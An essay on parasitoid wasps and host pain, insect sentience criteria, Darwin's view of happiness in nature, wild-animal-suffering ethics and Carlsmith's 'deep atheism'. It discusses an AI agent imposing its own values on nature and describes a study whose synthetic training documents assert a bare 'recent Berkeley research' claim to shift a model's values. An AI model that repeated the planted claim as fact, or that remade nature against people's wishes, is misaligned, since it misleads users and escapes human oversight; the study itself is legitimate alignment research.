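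A further difficulty is that a parasitoid wasp may control its host's behaviour. The clearest case is the tobacco hornworm, a large caterpillar, and the braconid wasp *Cotesia congregata*. According to Adamo, Kovalko and colleagues (2016), in *The parasitic wasp Cotesia congregata uses multiple mechanisms to control host (Manduca sexta) behaviour*, the female injects about 150 eggs, and the larvae live on nutrients in the caterpillar's blood without damaging its tissues. The caterpillar eats and behaves normally during this stage, perhaps simply because it has no injury to feel.

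The larvae, often more than a hundred of them, injure the caterpillar when they scrape their way out through its skin. A hornworm normally strikes with its jaws at anything that hurts it, which would kill the larvae. Adamo and colleagues pressed fine filaments, each bending at a known force, against the skin of ten hornworms while larvae were emerging. None of the ten reacted when touched within a millimetre of a larva, even with the thickest filament. They did strike when touched five to ten millimetres away, so they were numb at the wounds rather than paralysed. A day later the skin around the exit holes was sensitive again.

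So the most gruesome moment in this life cycle may be one of the less painful ones. The days afterwards look worse, because the hornworm has regained sensation around its wounds, never feeds again, and takes up to two weeks to starve. *Is direct bodyguard manipulation a parasitoid-induced stress sleep?* adds that such hosts strike even when lightly stroked with a brush, possibly because the wasps' emergence raises octopamine, a stress hormone that can make sensory cells more responsive. But the hornworm is only a partial guide to Darwin's example. An ichneumonid larva that eats its host's fat and organs injures it well before leaving, and this experiment doesn't show whether that host is numb.

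Other hosts stop reacting because of the wasp's venom. Rana, Emanuel and colleagues (2022), in *Suppression of host nocifensive behavior by parasitoid wasp venom*, studied cockroaches that a parasitoid wasp had stung in the brain. The cockroaches no longer tried to escape from harmful stimuli, though the nerve cells that carry the signals to the brain responded normally. If cockroaches can feel pain, a stung one might be in pain and unable to act on it, or the venom might have blocked the feeling as well.

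Caterpillars can also suppress their own reactions. In *Caterpillars suppress nocifensive behaviours during the quiescent 'sphinx' state*, Kondakath, Messinger and colleagues (2025) found that a tap on the head makes a hornworm tuck its head under and keep still. In 119 trials in which they heated small patches of skin with a laser, caterpillars in this posture were less likely to strike or pull away than active ones. When the researchers cut the nerves connecting the brain to the rest of the body, the caterpillars stopped adopting the posture. The brain therefore helps control whether a hornworm reacts to damage, so the reaction is more than a fixed reflex. The brain could still do this without the caterpillar feeling anything.

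### Eight criteria

Gibbons, Crump and colleagues (2022), in *Can insects feel pain?*, reviewed the evidence for six orders of insects. They used eight criteria that the philosopher Jonathan Birch and colleagues had drawn up to assess animals such as crabs and octopuses:

1. The animal has nociceptors, the nerve cells that detect harmful stimuli.
2. Its brain has regions that combine information from different sources.
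3. Its nociceptors are connected to those regions.
4. Painkillers, or similar substances in its own body, alter its response to harm.
5. It trades off avoiding harm against other goals, such as food.
6. It protects or tends its injuries in a flexible way.
7. It learns to associate other things with harm and avoids them.
8. It values painkillers when it is injured.

No single criterion establishes pain, but Crump, Gibbons and colleagues (2023), in *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects' welfare?*, argue that each one an animal meets makes pain more likely. Adult flies, mosquitoes, cockroaches and termites met six, which the reviewers called strong evidence. Crabs and their relatives had met five in the earlier assessment, which led Britain to include them in its animal welfare law in 2022. Adult butterflies and moths met three or four, which the reviewers called "substantial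 evidence". Caterpillars in their last instar, the final growth stage before they pupate, also met three or four.

Gibbons and colleagues found no good evidence that any insect failed a criterion, but Barrett, one of the reviewers, explained in the discussion of *Short research summary* that there is very little data either way for most combinations of insect order and criterion. She also said that the results do not yield any particular probability that insects feel pain. The criteria do exclude some animals, since a roundworm with 302 neurons fails the second.

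The gaps in the evidence are largest for young insects. Evidence about adult moths is a poor substitute for evidence about caterpillars, because the insect's body and nervous system change a great deal in the pupa. Faunalytics' *Sentience Of Adult Versus Juvenile Insects* describes a review of five species in which there was direct evidence on only 19 of 150 traits relevant to sentience or welfare.

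More recent experiments have strengthened the case that several other insects can suffer. Asterisk's *The case for insect consciousness* reports that fruit flies normally flee from heat at 42°C, but flies that have lost a leg flee at 38°C. The ant study found a similar lasting hypersensitivity. *Da forskerne svei følehornet til sirisser* (Bergstrøm, 2026) reports that crickets reacted as if in pain when researchers burned their antennae. In humans, hypersensitivity after an injury often accompanies lasting pain. But nerve cells can become more sensitive without the animal feeling anything, so these results are suggestive at most.

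The biologist Shelley Adamo, who took part in the hornworm experiment, thinks insect pain is unlikely. In *Is it pain if it does not hurt?* (2019), Adamo argues that human pain depends on a network that combines signals of damage with memory, emotion and self-awareness, and that there is little evidence that insects have one. A simpler circuit might produce modest pain, but Adamo doubts that insects would benefit enough from it to justify the extra neurons. Simple artificial systems already produce adaptive behaviour and, as far as anyone can tell, feel nothing.

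The argument from anatomy is the weaker of the two. Birds lack the layered cortex of mammals and few people doubt that they feel pain, so a brain can apparently produce pain without one. *The exploration of consciousness in insects* makes the converse point that chimpanzees have the brain areas humans use for speech, but do not speak. The argument that feeling would take too many resources is harder to answer, but it assumes that feeling requires neurons beyond those an insect already needs to learn and to weigh its goals. Nobody knows whether it does. It would therefore be rash to rule out suffering in a well-grown caterpillar, but the evidence is much weaker for one that has just hatched.

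### Darwin on happiness

Darwin took it for granted that lower animals suffer, but he judged that happiness "decidedly prevails" over misery. He admitted that this would be very difficult to prove. He gave his reasons in his autobiography, in a section reprinted as *My Religious Belief*. His family cut some of his remarks on religion from the first edition in 1887, and Nora Barlow restored them in *The Autobiography of Charles Darwin* (1958).

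Darwin argued from natural selection that if all the members of a species habitually suffered to an extreme degree, they would neglect to breed, and that there is no reason to think this has often happened. Pain is useful against a sudden danger, but lasting pain depresses an animal and makes it less active. Pleasure can last without that effect, and it stimulates action. Selection should therefore have made pleasure the usual guide to behaviour, and Darwin's examples were the pleasures of daily meals, exertion, company and family affection.

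This is a good argument about animals that live long enough to breed, but in most species the great majority die young, and selection works through the survivors. A moth population can persist if two offspring from each pair survive, however badly the others fare. Darwin's examples also favour his conclusion, because they include the pleasures of family life, which few moths experience.

Darwin's view that happiness outweighs misery has a partial defence that he did not give. Caterpillars that die young inherit much the same nervous system as those that survive. If pleasure in eating helped their parents to grow, the ones that die young probably feel it too, until something kills them. But, as Kahane observed, natural selection does nothing to make dying easier.

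### Two hundred eggs

Suppose that a moth lays 200 eggs and that two of the offspring survive to breed, which keeps the population steady. Let *b* be the value of a full life, and *d* the badness of an early death, after subtracting anything good in the short life before it. The total for the family is

2*b* − 198*d*

This is positive only if *b* is more than 99 times *d*. A few weeks of feeding and flying would have to outweigh 99 early deaths, which seems unlikely if those deaths are at all painful.

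But the figure of 198 assumes that every offspring that dies can feel something. If half of the 200 die as eggs that feel nothing, only 98 deaths count. The total becomes 2*b* − 98*d*, and *b* has to be more than 49 times *d* for happiness to outweigh suffering. If only eight of the offspring that die live long enough to become sentient, the total is 2*b* − 8*d*, and *b* only has to be more than four times *d*. The result depends heavily on when an insect begins to feel, which is where Gibbons and colleagues found the least evidence.

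The value of *d* is just as uncertain. A caterpillar that enjoys two weeks of eating before a bird swallows it may have had a good life on balance, in which case *d* is negative and the total is positive however many die. A caterpillar that starves over several days probably has not had a good life on balance. Someone who knew exactly what each caterpillar felt would still have to decide how many hours of mild pleasure make up for an hour of agony, and people disagree about that even for their own lives.

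### Ng's model and its correction

In 1995, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng tried to use evolutionary theory to work out whether suffering outweighs enjoyment in nature, in the paper that proposed "welfare biology" as a science of how well living things fare. Ng treated enjoyment and suffering as rewards and penalties that motivate an animal to survive and breed, and assumed that producing either one uses the body's resources. Natural selection should then favour providing enough motivation with the fewest resources. Since far more animals fail to survive and breed than succeed, Ng concluded that suffering probably exceeds enjoyment.

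In 2019 Ng and Zach Groff found a mistake in the model. Once they corrected it, the pessimistic conclusion no longer followed, and either suffering or enjoyment could predominate.

A simplified version shows why. Let *E* be the enjoyment of an animal that succeeds and *S* the suffering of one that fails, and suppose that what motivates the animal is the gap between them, *E* + *S*. If one in a hundred succeeds, as with the moth, the body pays for suffering 99 times as often as for enjoyment. Selection should therefore make the suffering of each failure smaller than the enjoyment of each success. How much smaller depends on how quickly the costs rise:

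- If the cost rises with the square of the feeling's intensity, the cheapest arrangement makes *E* exactly 99 times *S*. Total enjoyment and total suffering are then equal.
- If the cost rises with the cube, *E* is only about ten times *S*, and total suffering is about ten times total enjoyment.
- If the cost rises more slowly than the square, enjoyment comes out ahead.

Biologists have not measured these costs, so the model cannot settle whether misery outweighs happiness. It does show that a ratio of 99 to one between *b* and *d* is less absurd than it first appears, because selection itself may increase the difference between them. The model is also crude, because a death can hurt for reasons unrelated to motivation.

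### How good wild lives are

The philosopher Oscar Horta thinks suffering outweighs happiness in nature, mainly because so many animals die young. A single cod can lay millions of eggs, and Horta argues that many of the young that hatch die soon afterwards, often painfully, before they can enjoy much. On this view, wild animal suffering is the normal result of how animals reproduce, and cases such as the wasp are only the most striking examples.

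Horta is right that the animals people usually picture, such as a healthy adult deer, are very unrepresentative. But the number of deaths is weaker evidence for his conclusion than it seems, because most of the young are tiny and newly hatched, and these are the animals whose sentience is most in doubt. Heather Browning and Walter Veit argued in *Positive Wild Animal Welfare* (2023) that the usual evidence for a predominance of suffering is weak and that many wild animals may have good lives. They think that until scientists have better ways of measuring welfare in the wild, intuitions can support either conclusion. This is a fair criticism of Horta, and it applies equally to Darwin's confidence that happiness prevails.

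The amount of suffering in nature could be enormous whether or not happiness outweighs it. Richard Dawkins wrote in *River Out of Eden* (1995) that the yearly total is "beyond all decent contemplation", and his examples include animals that parasites eat from within. He made no corresponding claim about the total amount of pleasure, so his remark does not contradict Darwin's judgment.

Darwin thought suffering remained a religious problem even if happiness outweighed it. Shortly after arguing that happiness prevails, he called the existence of suffering a strong argument against an intelligent first cause. He rejected the idea that suffering serves to improve people morally, because other sentient beings vastly outnumber humans and often suffer greatly without any such improvement. If an omnipotent God could have given caterpillars their pleasures without creating the wasp, those pleasures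 do not explain why the wasp exists.

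## What a powerful agent should do about the wasp

Arguments from evil assume that a good being who could spare the caterpillar would do so unless it had a strong reason not to. If that is true of any good being, it should also be true of people, and of any machines they build, once they have the power to act. The argument runs:

1. Anyone who can prevent severe suffering without losing something equally important ought to prevent it.
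2. The wasp causes caterpillars severe suffering.
3. People or machines may one day be able to prevent that suffering without losing anything equally important.
4. If so, they ought to prevent it.

Premise 1 is close to the principle Rowe applied to God and the burning fawn. The philosopher Peter Singer used a nearly identical principle in 1972 to argue that people in rich countries should give to famine relief. Premise 2 depends on whether caterpillars feel anything. The biggest difference between God and people concerns premise 3.

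An omnipotent God could spare the caterpillar, feed the wasp and protect the crops all at once. A creator also chooses the whole system, while people inherit one they barely understand. Suppose someone removed every ichneumonid from a forest where each moth lays 200 eggs. Once the moth population settled at a new level, 198 of the 200 offspring would still die before breeding, killed by hunger, disease or birds instead of wasps. The caterpillars would be better off only if those deaths were less painful, and starvation may well be worse.

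Some of the reasons theologians offer for God's inaction don't excuse people. One is that intervening would disrupt the regular laws of nature, but a vet can treat a sick deer without disrupting them. Another is that evolution was the only way to produce complex animals, but it has now produced them, so this doesn't justify letting their suffering continue.

Ignorance is a much better excuse for people than for an all-knowing God, but it causes trouble for believers who say that God has reasons we cannot see. Michael Almeida and Graham Oppy argued in 2003 that if some unknown good may depend on the fawn's suffering, then for all we know we should leave the fawn to burn. Believers can sensibly answer that people have to act on the reasons they can see, but then they have the same reason to help the fawn as anyone else.

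God's duty to rescue caterpillars therefore extends to us only if we know how to do it without causing as much harm elsewhere. Nobody knows how now, so nobody is at fault for failing to do it. An agent that did know how could no longer say, as an atheist can today, that no one is responsible for the caterpillar's death.

### Huxley and Gould on learning from nature

In *Evolution and Ethics*, a lecture he gave at Oxford in 1893, Thomas Huxley attacked the idea that society should copy the struggle for existence. He argued that evolution may explain how good and bad tendencies arose, but that the thief and the murderer follow nature as much as the philanthropist does. In his view, ethical progress depends on "combating" the cosmic process, and its aim is "the fitting of as many as possible to survive".

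Huxley was talking about human society, and his aim would be disastrous for moths. If all 200 young survived, they would strip the forest and then starve. Huxley understood this problem and later wrote that a human colony without a struggle for existence would soon outgrow its land.

Gould discussed Huxley's view in his essay on the wasp, but he thought that nature contains no moral message. We cannot learn from the facts of nature how to alter or preserve the world ethically. This refutes the argument that the wasp's way of feeding must be acceptable because it is natural. It also means that the wasp is not wicked. But the caterpillar's suffering may still matter, just as people rescue earthquake survivors even though nobody is to blame for the earthquake.

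Effective altruists can accept all of this. Their premise is that suffering matters whatever causes it, and they do not claim to have learned that from nature.

### How advocates for wild animals use the wasp

Few writers on wild animal suffering explicitly argue from God's duty to ours. Horta (2015), in *The Problem of Evil in Nature*, comes closest. He opens with Darwin's remark about the Devil's chaplain, then quotes the wasp sentence, without its clause about a cat playing with mice, to show that attacks by other animals troubled Darwin. But his main argument is about the number of animals that die young, and it doesn't depend on the letter. He concludes that people should intervene wherever they can reduce the total harm, but not where helping some animals would hurt more of them elsewhere.

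Brian Tomasik discusses the wasp without mentioning Darwin's letter in *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering* (2009), an essay on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website. He says he would rather not exist than be born an insect and die in a spider's web, and that being eaten alive for weeks by an ichneumon wasp might be even worse. He cites Gould for the example and adds that caterpillars may not feel pain.

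Tomasik thinks the uncertainty matters less than it seems, because there are about 10¹⁸ insects. He multiplies the amount of possible suffering by the probability that it is real. Suppose, with invented numbers, that insects have a 1 per cent chance of being sentient and that each would then count for a thousandth as much as a human. Their expected weight would be

10¹⁸ × 0.01 × 0.001 = 10¹³

This is more than a thousand times the weight of all living humans. The calculation shows why some effective altruists take insects seriously, but its result depends heavily on two numbers that nobody knows. Tomasik himself notes that the argument weakens if the intensity of an experience depends on how much nervous tissue an animal devotes to it.

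### What people could do

Despite these numbers, Tomasik opposes quick fixes. He wants research into which animals are sentient, how they feel from day to day and which ecosystems contain the least suffering. He also wants advocates to persuade others to care about wild animal suffering, so that people with better technology do not spread it to other planets or into computer simulations. His most concrete suggestion is to make insecticides kill faster or less painfully, since farmers will use them anyway.

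Other proposals extend what people already do. Since the late 1970s, European governments have scattered baits containing rabies vaccine and have eliminated the disease from foxes in much of the continent. On Assateague Island, off the coast of Maryland, managers limit the size of a wild horse herd by darting the mares with a contraceptive, and the treated mares live longer. These programmes mainly serve human purposes, but the charity Animal Ethics cites such measures as evidence that helping wild animals is feasible.

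Contraception is especially relevant to Horta's argument because it reduces the number of animals that die young. If a moth laid 20 eggs instead of 200 and two of the young still survived to breed, 18 would die early instead of 198. But nobody knows how to do this for moths, and the survival rate of the young would have to rise tenfold to keep the population steady.

The closest precedent for acting against the wasp is the campaign against the New World screwworm, a fly whose maggots eat the living flesh of cattle, deer and sometimes people. From the 1950s, the United States and its neighbours released huge numbers of sterilised flies. A female usually mates only once, so if her mate is sterile she leaves no young. The campaign cleared the fly from North America and most of Central America, though it has since returned to Mexico. Governments acted to protect cattle, but also spared many wild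 deer a horrible death. Ichneumonids differ from the screwworm in that they are tens of thousands of species, many of which control pests, and there is more doubt about whether their victims suffer.

### Side effects, wildness and independence

Singer is sceptical about intervening in nature. When asked whether people should stop lions from eating gazelles, he replied, in a passage Tomasik quotes, that humans would probably increase total suffering by interfering. Tomasik answers that most past interventions were never meant to help wild animals, and that many may have reduced suffering anyway by destroying habitat. The first point is fair, but the second assumes that most wild lives are bad, which nobody has established. If that assumption is wrong, Tomasik is counting an enormous loss as a benefit. This uncertainty is a good reason to start with small, reversible measures.

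People also change water levels, soils and the climate whether or not they think about animals. The journal version of *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering* therefore says the question is often how to intervene rather than whether to. Not knowing the side effects is a reason for caution about farms and dams as well as vaccines.

Some environmental philosophers object that ecosystems or species have a value of their own, which may outweigh the suffering of individual animals. Horta replies that they apply this view inconsistently, since they would never kill people to protect a forest, even though humans damage ecosystems far more than other animals do. He also argues that if we had to suffer as wild animals do in order to enjoy contemplating nature, we would decide the pleasure was not worth it. These are good replies to anyone who thinks that only ecosystems or species matter, but they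 are less effective against someone who values both wildness and individual animals, and who thinks that turning every forest into a managed garden would lose something important.

In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka defended the independence of wild animals by comparing their communities to sovereign nations, which outsiders may help after a disaster but should not govern. Horta answered in 2013 that a community in which almost all the young die resembles a failed state, and that sovereignty is no reason to leave its members without help. The comparison suits elephants, which live in families and pass on knowledge, much better than it suits caterpillars, since a caterpillar with a larva inside it has very little independence to protect.

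### A designer without kindness

In *An Alien God* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, quoted the wasp sentence from Darwin's letter to show that nature has a maker of a sort, natural selection, but one with no mind or kindness. Natural selection is unaffected by how the host feels.

Yudkowsky observed that the wasp could anaesthetise its prey with almost no loss to itself. A human opponent might agree to such a small concession, but with evolution "There's no one to argue with." Selection favours a painkiller only if it helps the wasp leave more young. The hornworm's numbness around the emerging *Cotesia* larvae fits this explanation well, since it protects the larvae from the caterpillar's jaws.

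The essay gets two details wrong. Yudkowsky says the wasp paralyses its prey, which does not fit the caterpillars in Darwin's sentence. He also writes that Darwin "suspected a non-standard Creator", when Darwin doubted that God had expressly designed each creature. Neither mistake affects the main point that a process can be extremely good at producing designs without being morally good.

### From the wasp to deep atheism

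In *Deep atheism and AI risk* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses "shallow atheism" to mean rejecting a perfect God because of cases like the wasp. Deep atheism is mistrust of nature as well as God, and then of intelligence itself. Carlsmith mainly attributes deep atheism to Yudkowsky, though he sympathises with much of it.

If a perfect God made everything, some good lies behind whatever exists in nature, even if we cannot see it. Without such a God, we have no general reason to expect what exists to be good. Carlsmith adds that for something to be good, its parts usually have to be arranged in a particular way, like the sand in a sandcastle, so most arrangements will be neither good nor bad. He admits that this argument is not rigorous. Someone who thinks that only the absence of suffering matters should expect most arrangements of matter to be fine, at least before considering evidence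 such as the wasps.

The second step concerns intelligence, which Carlsmith describes as a product of nature. Intelligence helps an agent learn facts and get what it wants, but it cannot supply the agent's most basic aims. A very intelligent machine that wanted only to make paperclips would make them efficiently. Humans care about love and friendship because of how their minds evolved, and a machine with a different origin might not care about them.

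A moral realist, who thinks that some things are good or bad whatever anyone believes, can reply that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover which things are good or bad, just as it would discover mathematics. Carlsmith argues that if moral facts have no influence on the natural world, it is hard to see why human intuitions should match them. If they do influence minds through reason, then aliens and advanced machines should come to agree with us about morality, a prediction that could fail. A realist may also say that the machines would know what is good but might not care, in which case realism offers little protection.

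Some readers answered that mathematical truths do not affect the natural world either, yet minds that evolved separately would probably all discover numbers. This is a reasonable reply to the first half of Carlsmith's choice. But mercy differs from arithmetic in that a wasp can survive without it, while anyone who wants to build a bridge needs arithmetic.

Other readers objected that trust and distrust are attitudes towards people, so to distrust nature is still to treat it as a person. Carlsmith invites this objection by writing of nature's "blank stare", but in a later essay he explains that by trustworthy he means roughly that something "can be counted on to end up good", a sense in which a person can also distrust a bridge. In *Notes on deep atheism*, Nielsen (2025) asks whether horror at the wasp is merely provincial, the product of one species' evolutionary history. The horror may be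 provincial, but if the caterpillar is in pain, that is bad for the caterpillar whether or not any human is horrified. Nielsen also points out that people can understand the universe, indifferent as it is, and build places in it where life goes well.

The wasp supports only part of the argument about AI. It clearly shows that a process can have great power to produce designs without any kindness. But evolution can't consider interests, so it didn't choose to disregard the caterpillar's. People train AI systems on human writing and try to give them particular values, so a system's indifference to suffering would need a different explanation from evolution's indifference.

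### The temptation to control everything

In a lecture at Stanford in October 2024, Carlsmith warned about where deep atheism can lead. He argued that people who trust neither nature nor other minds will tend to conclude that the future can go well only if they control it themselves. The same reasoning would lead each of them to fear everyone else, and it has no obvious stopping point short of wanting to be "dictator of the universe". He also worried about people who seize what belongs to others or impose their values on future generations.

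Carlsmith's remedy is to rely more on the norms people already use to live with those who disagree with them, such as tolerance and property rights. If your neighbour has a backyard hobby you think worthless, you leave him alone. But Carlsmith adds that the neighbour may not torture anyone there. The wasp is a hard case for this view because the forest looks like somebody else's backyard, and something like torture may be going on in it.

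Carlsmith accepts that people may sometimes change nature. In the last essay in his series, he insists that "bad things are bad", natural or not, and elsewhere he gives the eradication of smallpox as an example of people making the world better. He also thinks that someone can love the world without trusting it. This position is attractive, but it leaves open how much of nature a powerful agent may change.

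Yudkowsky's story *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) is a good test of these ideas. Human explorers meet an alien species that eats most of its children, who are conscious and die in agony. The aliens have thought about the practice and consider it the essence of goodness. Many of the humans want to stop them by force. Then a third, far more powerful species arrives. It has abolished its own pain, is appalled that humans let their children suffer, and proposes to change both other species. In one ending humanity submits, and in the other the humans blow up a star to keep the third species away, killing a great many people.

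Human children do not choose their pain any more than the alien children do, and this is the third species' complaint. It weakens the argument that the humans may interfere because the alien children are victims, whereas human pain is humanity's own business. A rule that lets the humans rescue the alien children therefore seems to let the third species remake humanity, unless it also depends on how much suffering is at stake and how much of a people's way of life the rescue would destroy.

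The wasp is an easier case in one respect, because it has no considered values to override. But an agent that changed how wasps feed would still be imposing its values on people, many of whom want forests to stay wild. Carlsmith's norms suggest that the agent should persuade them first, and that anaesthetising caterpillars would be easier to justify than abolishing wasps, since it would change less of what those people value.

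### Training AI systems to care about animals

An AI system powerful enough to change nature would act on whatever concern for animals its training had given it. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, tried to increase that concern in Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. They trained one copy on about 2,700 documents that linked being a helpful AI assistant with compassion for animals. Another model wrote these documents, many in the style of institutional reports. For comparison, they trained a second copy on questions about animals with compassionate answers.

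They tested both copies with 26 questions on subjects such as farming, wildlife management and unfamiliar species. The model that had written the documents also marked each answer pass or fail on whichever of 13 criteria applied, including whether the answer acknowledged evidence of sentience and whether it avoided unwarranted certainty. They then gave both copies ordinary training that had nothing to do with animals, and tested them again:

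| Further ordinary training | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 examples | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 examples | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents worked much better at first, but their advantage had almost disappeared after further training on 5,000 ordinary examples. The paper's list of contributions describes the gains as surviving later training, which is true of some of its other comparisons but not this one. In one of those other comparisons, a model trained on the animal documents also showed more compassion towards humans than a model trained on documents about urban density.

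Even the initial gap is hard to interpret, because the first copy learned from about 27 times as much relevant text as the second, and nobody has checked whether the AI judge agrees with human experts. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also started this comparison from a model that had already learned to follow instructions. They note that other researchers, who started with an untrained assistant, found that values from documents lasted better, so the order of training may matter.

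The test measures whether a model mentions animals' interests and reasons carefully about them. It does not show what a model would do if it could redesign a forest, and a model could score well even if it would intervene far too readily. The method also raises Carlsmith's worry about how people shape the values of other minds. He contrasts rational debate with brainwashing, and these documents are closer to brainwashing. By design, they contain no arguments that animals matter, and one template includes the bare claim that "recent Berkeley research" found that helpful AI systems naturally develop empathy for non-human beings.
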